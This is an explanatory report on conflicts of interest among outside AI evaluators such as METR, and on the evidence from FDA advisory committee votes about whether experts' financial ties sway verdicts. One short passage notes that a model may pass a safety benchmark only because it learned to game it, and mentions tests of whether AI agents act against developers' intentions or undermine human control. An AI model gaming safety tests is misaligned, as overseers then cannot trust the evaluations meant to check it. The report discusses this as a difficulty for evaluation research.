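# Managing conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

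## What counts as a conflict of interest in AI evaluation

AI evaluation means testing AI models to find out what they can do, how they behave and what harm they could cause. Developers, the companies that build the models, run many of these tests themselves. They also have the most to gain from a reassuring result, so governments, investors and lately the developers too want evaluators, who are people or organisations outside the company that test its models or review its safety claims. An evaluator has a conflict of interest when something other than accuracy, such as money, a future job or a published prediction, could sway their judgment. Few people can do this work, and many of those who can have worked for a developer, depend on donors who own part of one, or have taken a public stand on how dangerous AI is.

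### Who evaluates, and for whom

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, includes government AI safety institutes, academics, independent researchers and specialist organisations among the possible evaluators. Of the specialists, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) comes up most often in the disputes of 2026. It is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Commercial firms have also begun to take part. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

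AI evaluators' work includes test scores, investigations of incidents, and critiques of developers' own safety reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

The readers of such reports mostly cannot check them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need outside assessment, and that much of the evidence is confidential and takes an expert to interpret. The law may soon require such assessment, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

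Evaluations also depend heavily on the evaluator's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a safety benchmark only because it learned to game the benchmark in training. Cotra works at METR, but the essay presents only Cotra's own views. If Cotra is right, two competent evaluators can reach different verdicts from the same records, and a secondary interest could influence which verdict an evaluator reaches.

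### A risk, not a finding of bias

The usual definition comes from medicine. According to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a professional has a conflict of interest when their situation puts their judgment about a primary interest at risk of undue influence from a secondary one. A medical researcher's primary interest is sound research, and an AI evaluator's is an accurate verdict. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or family. Most are respectable, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest.

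Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it influences the evaluator, so saying that an evaluator has one does not accuse them of dishonesty. People with a conflict often answer that money would never sway them, or that critics should judge only the work. The National Academies reply that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, that influence can operate without the person noticing, and that most people who depend on a decision cannot judge its quality. Those who can may find the error only after the damage is done. These points also apply to AI, where readers of a report usually cannot see the model or the company records behind it.

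### The kinds of tie

A financial tie is pay, grants, shares, consulting or a job offer that links an expert to a party with a stake in the outcome. Shares are the clearest case, because a researcher who owns part of a developer loses money if a harsh verdict lowers its value. Anthropic accepts that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A developer can also hold a stake in an evaluator. In a critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, named Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026.

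The same post also gives examples of professional ties. One researcher left a salaried job at OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Another consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote an outside evaluation of its model GPT-4o. While METR was assessing Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company. The job talks seem the most troubling because the company under review could still grant or withhold the reward. The influence of past pay fades with time, and journals limit how far back disclosures must go; Bak-Coleman cites the 48 months that *PNAS* uses.

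It also matters whether the expert has ties to one company or several. An exclusive tie is a financial tie to the company under review and to none of its competitors. An expert who consults for three rival developers has less reason to favour any one of them, but may have good reason to be lenient towards the industry.

An evaluator can have a conflict of interest through a partner. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended.

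Indirect funding is money that reaches an evaluator through a donor or foundation with holdings in a developer. Suppose an early investor in a developer endows a charity that pays an evaluator's salaries. The money doesn't come from the developer, but the donor loses money if the evaluator's report hurts the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes this as the general pattern of the field and asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. The comparison is fair as a point about public trust, but for the funding to cause bias, the donor has to care about the verdict, and the evaluator has to know this and fear losing the next grant.

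An evaluator has access dependence when it needs a developer's continued consent to see the developer's models and records. This can happen even when no money changes hands. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it does use large amounts of free model time from them. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and to redact any part of it, meaning it could remove information from the public version. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A veto may also affect what reviewers write in a first draft, but that is harder to see. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work about researchers who rely on industry resources and feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that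 might endanger their future access. Thurnherr and colleagues expect evaluators who depend on repeat business from developers to feel a similar pressure to be lenient. Both argue from incentives, and neither measures the effect.

Opinions and causes can also create an interest. An intellectual conflict is a prior published position, research programme or professional commitment that a verdict would support or damage. A scientist who has predicted in print that the next generation of models will deceive their makers has a stake in the verdict on whether one of them does, and so does a scientist who has called the idea absurd. Organisations also hold positions. METR, for example, states on its website that humanity could lose control of AI.

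An evaluator has an advocacy tie if they work for, receive funding from or hold office in a group that campaigns for a policy outcome. An employee of a group that campaigns to halt AI development would have such a tie when reviewing a developer's safety case, as would an employee of a trade association that lobbies against regulation. Curi reports that critics have also attacked evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that finances much of the work on AI risk. A salary from a campaign that the movement funds would be an advocacy tie, but sympathy with the movement alone would not.

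### Four responses

Disclosure means telling the organiser, fellow panel members or the public about a tie so that they can discount the advice, but it does not remove the tie. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, warn that disclosure can become a moral licence to do nothing further.

Recusal aims to stop a conflict of interest from influencing the verdict by keeping the conflicted person out of a discussion, a vote or the whole evaluation. How well it works depends on how much of the process the person is excluded from. The American heart associations, in a policy that Bak-Coleman quotes, let a panellist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not the vote, so the panellist can still persuade the others.

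A waiver is official permission for an expert with a conflict of interest to take part because the panel needs expertise it would lose if they recused themselves. Granting one requires someone to decide openly that the expertise is worth the risk.

A balance rule applies to a panel as a whole instead of to each member, and requires that no one interest or viewpoint dominate it. Bero and Grundy outline one for a panel that awards research grants, in which the chair has no financial conflict, fewer than half the members have one, and the organisers seek out people who disagree.

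How to handle a conflict of interest depends partly on who else could do the evaluation. Under the conflict policy of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, its lawyers may recommend disclosure, an independent reviewer or full recusal. One factor they consider is whether a reasonable alternative reviewer exists.

### Why the pool is small

Often there is no evaluator without a conflict of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that has written its own conflict rules for the field, had twelve member organisations in November 2026, by Bak-Coleman's count. METR's website listed 25 technical staff that month, some of whom also do research unrelated to any particular company. Brundage and colleagues treat the need to increase the number of auditors quickly as one of the field's most urgent problems.

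People also move between evaluators, AI companies and funders. Bak-Coleman reports that Page Hedley, who heads the evaluator Guidelight, earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds are among METR's donors. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Proposals for reform also come from insiders. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, call for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs.

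Until recently, AI developers were almost the only place to learn how the most capable models behave, and AI companies told Curi that people from their own ranks are well suited to evaluate them. Developers also pay staff partly in shares, so many experts hold developer equity and may keep it when they leave to become evaluators. Readers cannot know about these holdings unless evaluators disclose them. A rule against any past or present tie to a developer would exclude many of the people with the skills to do evaluations.

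### Selection and influence

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much ties change verdicts, which can't be determined simply by comparing votes. In a hypothetical panel of 40 experts voting on whether a model is safe to release, eight of the ten with ties to the developer vote yes, as do 15 of the 30 without ties. The gap is 30 percentage points.

One explanation is influence: without the ties, only five of the ten would have voted yes, and the ties changed three votes. Another is selection: the developer hired people who already thought well of its models, all eight would have voted yes anyway, and the ties changed nothing. The votes look identical in both cases. In general,

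observed gap = effect of the ties on those who have them + gap that would exist between the two groups with no ties at all.

The second term can also be negative. Some people go to work for a developer because AI frightens them. If only three of the ten would have voted yes without their ties, then the ties changed five votes, an effect of 50 points, which is larger than the observed gap of 30 points. The same problem arises with advocacy groups, which tend to hire people who are already alarmed.

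The two explanations call for different remedies. If money changes experts' views, selling the shares or waiting out a cooling-off period should help. But if companies simply choose experts who already favor them, those experts will vote the same way after selling their shares, and only a balance rule will change the result. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need more than a tally. They could compare the same expert before and after a payment, compare experts who have exclusive ties with those tied to several rivals, or study payments whose terms were assigned at random.

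It is even harder to tell from a single verdict whether ties influenced an evaluator. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, so close ties do not guarantee a favorable verdict. But nobody knows what a reviewer without ties to the company would have written. An expert with ties may also be harsher, because of an old grievance or to prove independence.

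### Is a strong opinion a conflict?

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, while the smoker's experts worked unpaid. The judge considered the unpaid experts more biased because they had spent their careers on the research.

Bero and Grundy, who recount the case, think this is backwards. They offer three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from a mere interest. First, a person can in theory get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but can't discard their training or beliefs. Second, a conflict pushes in a consistent direction, unlike the desire for fame, which a scientist may satisfy on either side of a question. Third, a conflict can affect far more than one person's work, because a sponsor's money amplifies one viewpoint across a whole literature. They think people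 should state their opinions openly and balance them against contrary ones. Calling opinions conflicts, they argue, makes the problem look so universal that nobody addresses the financial conflicts.

*A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* found that 198 of 206 articles supported treating competing non-financial interests as conflicts, and seven opposed it. But these figures count opinions, and people who write about such interests are probably the ones who worry about them. According to *Understanding “interests”*, a historical study of the concept, there is less evidence of harm from non-financial interests than from financial ones, though that evidence is growing. The National Academies count the desire for recognition as a secondary interest, but defend rules that focus on money because money is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, not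 because it corrupts more.

Advocacy ties are hard to classify under this argument. Bero and Grundy count the advocacy positions of a researcher and the researcher's organisation as interests, not conflicts of interest. Yet a paid post in a campaign group seems to meet all three of their tests: the holder can resign from it, it pushes towards the group's known position, and the group's donors amplify that position well beyond one person. The belief that led someone to take the job, like any other belief, is not something they can resign from. An evaluator who leaves the campaign the day before joining a review panel has ended the tie but kept the opinion, and the two camps would disagree about whether any conflict remains.

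## Votes on FDA drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote in public on new drugs. Members declare their financial ties beforehand, so researchers can compare the votes of members with ties to drug companies with those of colleagues who heard the same evidence. These votes are the main evidence on whether disclosed ties change expert judgement. Researchers can use them to study both whether a tie makes a member more likely to vote for a drug and whether enough members vote differently to change the committee's recommendation.

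### How a committee meets

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Each of the two that review opioids has 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers. The agency adds temporary members when a meeting needs particular expertise, and an industry representative may attend but cannot vote.

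At a meeting on a new drug, the company that wants to sell it (the sponsor) usually presents its evidence. FDA staff and invited experts may also speak, and members of the public get a separate session. The committee then discusses the drug and votes on questions such as whether the FDA should approve it. The vote is only advice, but *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA goes against its committees only about one time in five.

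Before the meeting, each member reports on a confidential form any investments, employment, consulting, research contracts and paid speaking or writing related to the topic, along with the financial interests of their spouse and dependent children. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members report and do not check other sources.

An official opens the meeting by reading a statement about conflicts of interest. Researchers outside the agency have had to rely mostly on these statements because the disclosure forms are secret. The first team to study the votes in detail filed a freedom-of-information request for the forms, but the FDA denied it.

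### Two kinds of conflict in law

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law, bars federal employees from taking part in matters that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. Committee members count as temporary government employees, so the law covers them. The FDA can grant a waiver if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member outweighs the potential conflict. It must publish the type and size of the interest at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025, for example, it let a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms review an injection for leg pain.

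The other rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers ties that section 208 does not forbid but that could make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality, such as a close relationship with someone who has a stake in the decision. The FDA calls these "appearance issues". It can authorise the member to take part if the government's interest in the member's participation outweighs the doubt.

The FDA publishes waivers under section 208 but not authorisations under section 502. Its officials told GAO that federal ethics regulations generally forbid them to release authorisations. Waivers and authorisations are both fairly uncommon. The agency's 496 invitations to 17 meetings on opioids between 2018 and 2025 led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven authorisations.

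GAO also cites a 2017 study by Xu, Emenanjo, Ortwerth and Lurie of the link between appearance issues and votes. They counted 201 authorisations across 385 meetings from 2008 to 2014. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) report in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that 27% of meetings had at least one authorisation. One of the 2017 study's co-authors later urged the FDA to publish the authorisations, in testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024). Until it does, outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The secrecy also weakens every other study of these votes, because members with unpublished ties are counted as having none. If appearance issues also push members towards the sponsor, the measured gap between members with and without known ties is too small.

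### Ties to sponsors and ties to competitors

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) draws on transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting member disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal. Seventy-six of the meetings included an analysable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug.

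Three years later, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) extended the work under a contract with the FDA in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*. They studied 172 meetings held up to early 2008, including meetings of committees on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. They took 74 of these meetings from the earlier study, so the two sets of results are not independent.

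Both teams compared members at the same meeting, which is sensible because a drug's quality affects how everyone votes. They divided the share of members with ties who voted for the drug by the share of members without ties who did. A ratio above 1 means that members with ties were more likely to vote yes. For example, if 60% of members without ties vote yes, a ratio of 1.10 means that 66% of those with ties do. The brackets below show 95% confidence intervals.

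| Members with a tie to | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) |
| a competitor | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| either | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.21) |

Neither team found that members favour the companies that pay them. The estimates for sponsor ties are in the opposite direction, but they are too imprecise to show much. Unanimous votes cannot show a difference between members, and only 11 meetings with split votes in the first study and 39 in the second included anyone with a sponsor tie.

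The clearest pattern is that members with ties to a drug's competitors voted for it more often than members without conflicts did. Both teams checked this with a simulation. For each meeting, they took the share of yes votes among members without conflicts, say 60%, and gave each member with a conflict a 60% chance of voting yes. Repeating this many times shows how many yes votes to expect if ties make no difference. In the larger dataset, the expected number for members with competitor ties was about 82. They cast 95, just above the range that chance would usually produce.

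The FDA and Lurie's team disagreed about what this means. Lurie and colleagues treated any yes vote as good for the industry, and so concluded that conflicts and votes were weakly linked. The FDA replied that a member with a tie to a competitor serves that company by voting no. On this reading, the members voted against their own financial interests. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a campaign group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, and the FDA was defending its own committees. However, they shared their data and did not dispute the numbers.

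The FDA is right that money from a rival is a poor explanation for a yes vote, but these members were still more favourable than their colleagues. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a friendlier attitude to the industry, which would make the difference a result of selection rather than influence. They also suggest that the FDA may screen ties to the sponsor more strictly, so that the members most likely to be biased never vote. This could explain why sponsor ties showed no effect.

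Their paper also overstates the result in one place, where it presents the ratio of 1.10 as a 10% greater likelihood, for each person with a conflict, that the meeting would favour the drug. The ratio describes how individual members vote and cannot show how much each of them changes the committee's decision.

### Exclusive ties

Pham-Kanter (2014) used much more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. She also separated members who had ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. Ackerley and colleagues had counted members with both kinds of ties in each of their two groups, which could have hidden an effect of exclusive ties.

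Members with ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote for its drug than members with no ties. Their odds of voting yes (the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote) were 1.49 times as high. The odds ratio was 4.97 for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor but for none of its competitors. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

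Odds ratios sound larger than the differences in votes they describe. If half of the members without ties vote yes, the same model predicts yes votes from 60% of members with an exclusive tie, 54% of members with ties to both sides and 83% of members with an exclusive advisory-board seat. All three gaps shrink if more than half of the members without ties vote yes.

Members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone also tended to vote more favourably, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2016), a summary by the journal's publisher. Consulting was the most common tie, at 34% of the conflicts members reported, followed by ownership at 25%.

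The study's best-known result is the contrast between exclusive and multiple ties, but it is less certain than it looks. The published p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.04 to 2.14 for exclusive ties and 0.77 to 1.75 for ties to both sides, which overlap so much that the true effects could be the same. The interval for exclusive advisory-board seats is about 1.6 to 15, so an effect probably exists, but its size is very uncertain.

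### Why several ties might cancel out

If a committee member consults for both the sponsor and a rival that sells a drug for the same disease, a yes vote pleases one client and annoys the other, because approval would increase the sponsor's sales and reduce the rival's. The member therefore has little to gain either way. A member who consults only for the sponsor has no client who would lose from a yes vote. Pham-Kanter also suggested in an interview with Relias Media that someone with several clients depends less on any one of them.

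This works only when the companies want opposite things. In 2005 an FDA committee considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that work in the same way. A verdict against the whole class would have hurt all the makers, so a member with ties to all three would have had more reason to protect the drugs than a member with ties to only one. Lurie and colleagues report, from earlier accounts of the meeting, that 93% of the votes by members who had taken consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the votes by members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

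Selection could also explain the same pattern. A company may invite a scientist onto its advisory board because the scientist already believes in its drug. Experts whom many companies want to hire may be better at spotting a weak trial. In the same interview, Pham-Kanter said that members with multiple ties might simply have more expertise or be more sceptical.

Some results help to distinguish these explanations. If money biases members towards their clients, those with ties only to a competitor should be more likely to vote against the sponsor's drug, but none of the three studies found this. Pham-Kanter detected no bias in these members, and the two earlier studies found that members with competitor ties leaned towards the drug. This test is not decisive, because a competitor's consultant may gain little if one rival drug fails.

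The results for honoraria (speaking and similar fees) are harder to reconcile with the cancelling explanation. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties. Equal and opposite influences should leave a member's vote unchanged, so these members probably differed from their colleagues in other ways. The advisory-board result fits both explanations.

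A better test would compare the same member's votes with and without a tie, adjusting for drug quality. Members in Pham-Kanter's study cast about 11 votes each on average, so there may be enough repeat voters for this. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference abstract, outlined another approach, a statistical model that would use members' degrees, fields of expertise and scientific publications to separate each member's skill from any bias linked to their ties.

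For now, the votes do not justify treating multiple ties as safe. A rule that excluded only people with exclusive ties would also be easy to evade. Pham-Kanter warned that an expert worried about scrutiny could take on more clients to look like the unbiased experts in her data.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a 2026 systematic review by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, covered 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. It describes the evidence on whether members' ties are associated with their votes as mixed, with some studies finding no significant association. The result can also depend on how a tie is defined. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, and a negative link under a broader one.

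### Whether recommendations change

One way to test whether conflicts affect recommendations is to remove the votes of everyone with a conflict and recount. When Lurie and colleagues did this, the majority stayed the same at every meeting. Ackerley and colleagues found that the result changed at seven of the 139 meetings where someone had a conflict. Four of those results became ties, and two ties became majorities, one for the product and one against it.

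Excluding members with conflicts of interest would have reversed only one recommendation. In May 2007 a committee voted 9 to 6 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for children aged 12 to 59 months with no history of wheezing. The reversal came from removing members with ties to a competitor. Removing only those with ties to the sponsor would not have changed the outcome, so the sponsor's money cannot account for the result.

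Both teams also found that removing conflicted members usually reduced the drug's margin of victory. In the first study, the margin shrank at 31 meetings and grew at eight. Much of this pattern is arithmetic and isn't evidence of bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 and three members have conflicts, removing them leaves 9 to 0, a smaller margin, even though they voted like everyone else. When Ackerley and colleagues set aside the unanimous votes, removing members with sponsor ties made the result less favourable to the product at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

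The small number of changed recommendations is not surprising. The meetings in the larger dataset had about 12 members on average, and Pham-Kanter found that 13% of the people at a typical meeting had a conflict, which is one or two people. Even if a conflict made each of them 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the committee would gain less than a fifth of a yes vote on average. A bias of this size matters only when the vote is very close or when many members have ties to the same company. A review by two or three people would have much less protection against one member's bias.

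*Red Tape Tightrope* (2014), a law review article, discusses a close vote in which a committee favoured keeping the contraceptives Yaz and Yasmin on the market by 15 to 11. Four members with ties to Bayer, the drugs' maker, all voted with the majority. Removing their votes leaves the committee evenly split at 11 to 11, but nobody knows how the four would have voted without those ties, or how replacements would have voted.

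Recounting also assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way. But committee members discuss the drug before they vote, so someone with a tie could persuade colleagues who have none. How the meeting runs may also affect votes. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, an analysis of a heart-device panel's meetings from 1997 to 2005, found that members whose turn to speak came later were more likely to be in the minority. To look for group effects, Lurie et al. and Ackerley et al. checked whether committees with a larger share of conflicted members gave drugs more yes votes. Neither team found a statistically significant relationship.

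Golec and Cooper compared committees' decisions with what investors expected. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that committees with conflicts recommended approval 70.0% of the time and those without 69.1%. Committees with conflicts also produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised the market, although they made up most of the sample. This is only partly reassuring, because investors who know about members' ties can allow for them in advance, and then even a biased vote will not surprise them. Although the overall approval rates were similar, committees recommended approval 80.0% of the time when the conflicts leaned towards the drug, compared with 67.7% when they did not. The drugs may also have differed, so this gap does not show that the conflicts changed the votes.

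Lurie rejected the idea that conflicts are acceptable if they don't change the result, telling the Los Angeles Times in *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* that nobody would accept this standard for a jury. He has a point, because recounting votes without the conflicted members can show only whether past decisions would have changed, and the next vote may be closer. The jury comparison is imperfect, though, because the FDA needs people who understand the drug, while almost any adult can replace a juror.

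### Patients, advocates and sponsors' money

Committee members are mostly scientists and doctors, but many of the people who speak in the public session represent patients or a cause. These speakers are the closest match in this evidence to experts with advocacy ties. Rand and colleagues reviewed 1,481 testimonies from 161 drug committee meetings between 2015 and 2023, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*. Of the speakers, 82% supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest, typically money from a drug company to them or their organisation. The true share with a conflict may be higher, because the FDA encourages disclosure but does not require it.

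Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug. Because most speakers support approval, this difference corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 2. Gentilini and colleagues report larger odds ratios, from 3.0 to 6.1, in the earlier studies they reviewed. They consider the evidence on speakers much more consistent than the evidence on voting members.

Support for approval depended more on the type of speaker than on whether the speaker reported a conflict. Among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, 99% supported approval. Among public health advocates who did not represent a particular disease, 72% of testimonies did not support it. Anyone who knew a speaker's group could usually have guessed the testimony without knowing who had paid for the trip. Still, a patient who has taken a drug may well know something useful about it, and an advocate may know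 about harms that the patient has not seen.

Selection is probably strong here as well. Many of the patients had taken the drug in clinical trials, and those it helped have more reason to come and speak. Pham-Kanter similarly argues in *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* that people who put time and money into attending usually feel strongly about access to the drug, so their interests already match the sponsor's. Sponsors can add to this selection by choosing whom to help. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor flew a speaker to a meeting. Sponsors' money may affect which speakers the committee hears more than it affects what they say.

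Rand and colleagues did not design their study to test whether testimony changes committee votes or FDA decisions. Speakers can also pressure the agency directly, and committee votes would not show that influence. A committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, against full approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and 8 to 5 against accelerated approval, a faster route to market. BioWorld reports that the FDA approved the drug anyway after a public outcry and an internal debate.

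Some patient and consumer representatives have a vote. Kanter and Mankowitz studied those who attended 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022 and looked up which advocacy groups they were active in and who funded those groups. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, at least one was active in a group funded by the sponsor of the drug under review, and so had an indirect link to that sponsor.

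The study did not examine how these representatives voted, so it shows only that such ties are common. The committees often heard nothing about them. The FDA's draft guidance treats an active role in a group that the sponsor funds as an appearance issue, so the agency may have known about some of these ties and authorised them in private, and it may never have learned of others. The form has a section for such ties, headed "Other Involvements", but it takes up about 2% of the page space, and the instructions do not mention advocacy groups.

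## Excluding conflicted experts at the FDA, the EPA and the US vaccine committee

Recounting a vote without the conflicted members cannot show who would have replaced them. In three cases, US officials removed or excluded experts because of their ties, and others took their seats. Congress limited the number of conflicted members on FDA committees in 2007 and lifted the limit five years later. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its grants from its advisory committees. In 2025 the health secretary dismissed every member of the committee that recommends vaccines.

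### The FDA's cap on waivers

Pressure to limit the role of conflicted experts grew after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004. Critics pointed out that the FDA had given waivers to four of the six committee members who considered the drug in 1999 and recommended approval. According to Golec and Cooper's 2013 report for the Searle Civil Justice Institute, a policy institute at George Mason University, a 2005 bill to ban conflicted members outright failed. The milder FDA Amendments Act of 2007 lowered the largest financial interest for which the FDA could grant a waiver and capped the number of waivers.

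The cap limited waivers as a share of all places at committee meetings. GAO reports that it was 95% in fiscal year 2008 and fell by five percentage points a year to 75% in 2012. These are presumably percentages of an earlier waiver rate, since a cap that let conflicted members fill 95% of places would have had no effect.

The FDA soon had trouble filling seats. The head of its drug centre said it was hard to find people experienced in highly technical drug science, and a coalition of 80 patient groups lobbied Congress for a looser rule. Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*, a trade-press report from the time, describes recruitment as a persistent problem that worsened after 2007, although the FDA had reduced its vacancies. In 2012 Congress removed the cap. Susan Wood, a health policy professor, and Jillian Mador, a medical student, objected that the cap had protected the impartiality of drug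 reviews, as Medical Xpress (2013) reported.

The FDA's recruiting methods contributed to the shortage. In 2008 GAO interviewed agency staff and former committee members, who mostly agreed that the FDA and the drug companies wanted the same leading experts. But the FDA found candidates mainly by word of mouth, which produces few names, and GAO thought wider outreach might have eased the problem.

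The FDA did not go back to granting waivers often after the cap was lifted. From 2015 to 2024, it granted them to fewer than 4% of meeting participants each year. GAO also reports that the 17 drug committees that do not specialise in opioids issued 2,566 invitations between June 2018 and September 2024, which led to 123 recusals and to 51 waivers for conflicted experts the agency thought it needed. The cancer drugs committee accounted for 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers, while eight committees needed no waivers. A single cap for the whole agency therefore mainly constrains a few specialties.

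Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the FDA now uses its discretion. The agency used to publish a ten-step procedure for deciding whether a member had a financial conflict and whether the need for that member outweighed the conflict. It withdrew the procedure in 2019 to update it and had not published a replacement by March 2026, although the 2012 law requires guidance on the subject.

### What Cooper and Golec found

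The harm done by the cap depends on which experts the FDA lost. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, the 2019 paper by Cooper and Golec, is the main attempt to measure this. Cooper and Golec had already built a dataset of votes from 1997 to 2012 for their 2013 report. Law students went through the FDA's transcripts, rosters and conflict statements and recorded 5,719 votes at 316 meetings on 416 drugs. They also noted each member's role, degrees and field of expertise, and the number, size, type and source of any conflicts. A regression on these data can estimate how a conflict relates to the chance of a yes vote among otherwise similar members.

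In the 2013 report, experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time and those without 62.6%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The regression also showed no significant relationship between conflicts and votes. Removing every conflicted vote changed five recommendations, and removing only the votes of members with ties to the sponsor changed none.

These averages mix very different ties. From 2002 to 2012, 89.1% of the conflicts involved a competitor and 24.5% involved the sponsor, so at most about 11% involved the sponsor alone. Comparing all conflicted members with everyone else would probably miss a bias confined to members with ties only to the sponsor, which is the bias Pham-Kanter found.

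In the 2019 paper, the weak positive link between conflicts and yes votes becomes significantly negative under a broader measure of conflicts. If money bought votes and the broader measure only added trivial ties, the link should shrink towards zero rather than reverse. The people the broader measure adds probably differ from their colleagues in some other way, perhaps by having more expertise.

Cooper and Golec found that members' characteristics, including expertise, predicted votes better than money did. An earlier version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also lists associations with advocacy groups, which pushed some members towards approval and others against it. The published abstract no longer mentions advocacy groups, so that finding deserves less weight. But the 2013 report supports it, because a member's constituency predicted the vote better than a financial conflict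 did. With other factors held constant, consumer representatives were 22% less likely than experts to vote for approval, and patient representatives were 34% more likely.

Financial conflicts may influence patient and consumer representatives more than scientists. Patient representatives with conflicts voted yes 85.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for those without. For consumer representatives, the figures were 69.0% and 55.9%. Neither gap quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the two groups accounted for only 6% of the conflicts, so the estimates are based on few people.

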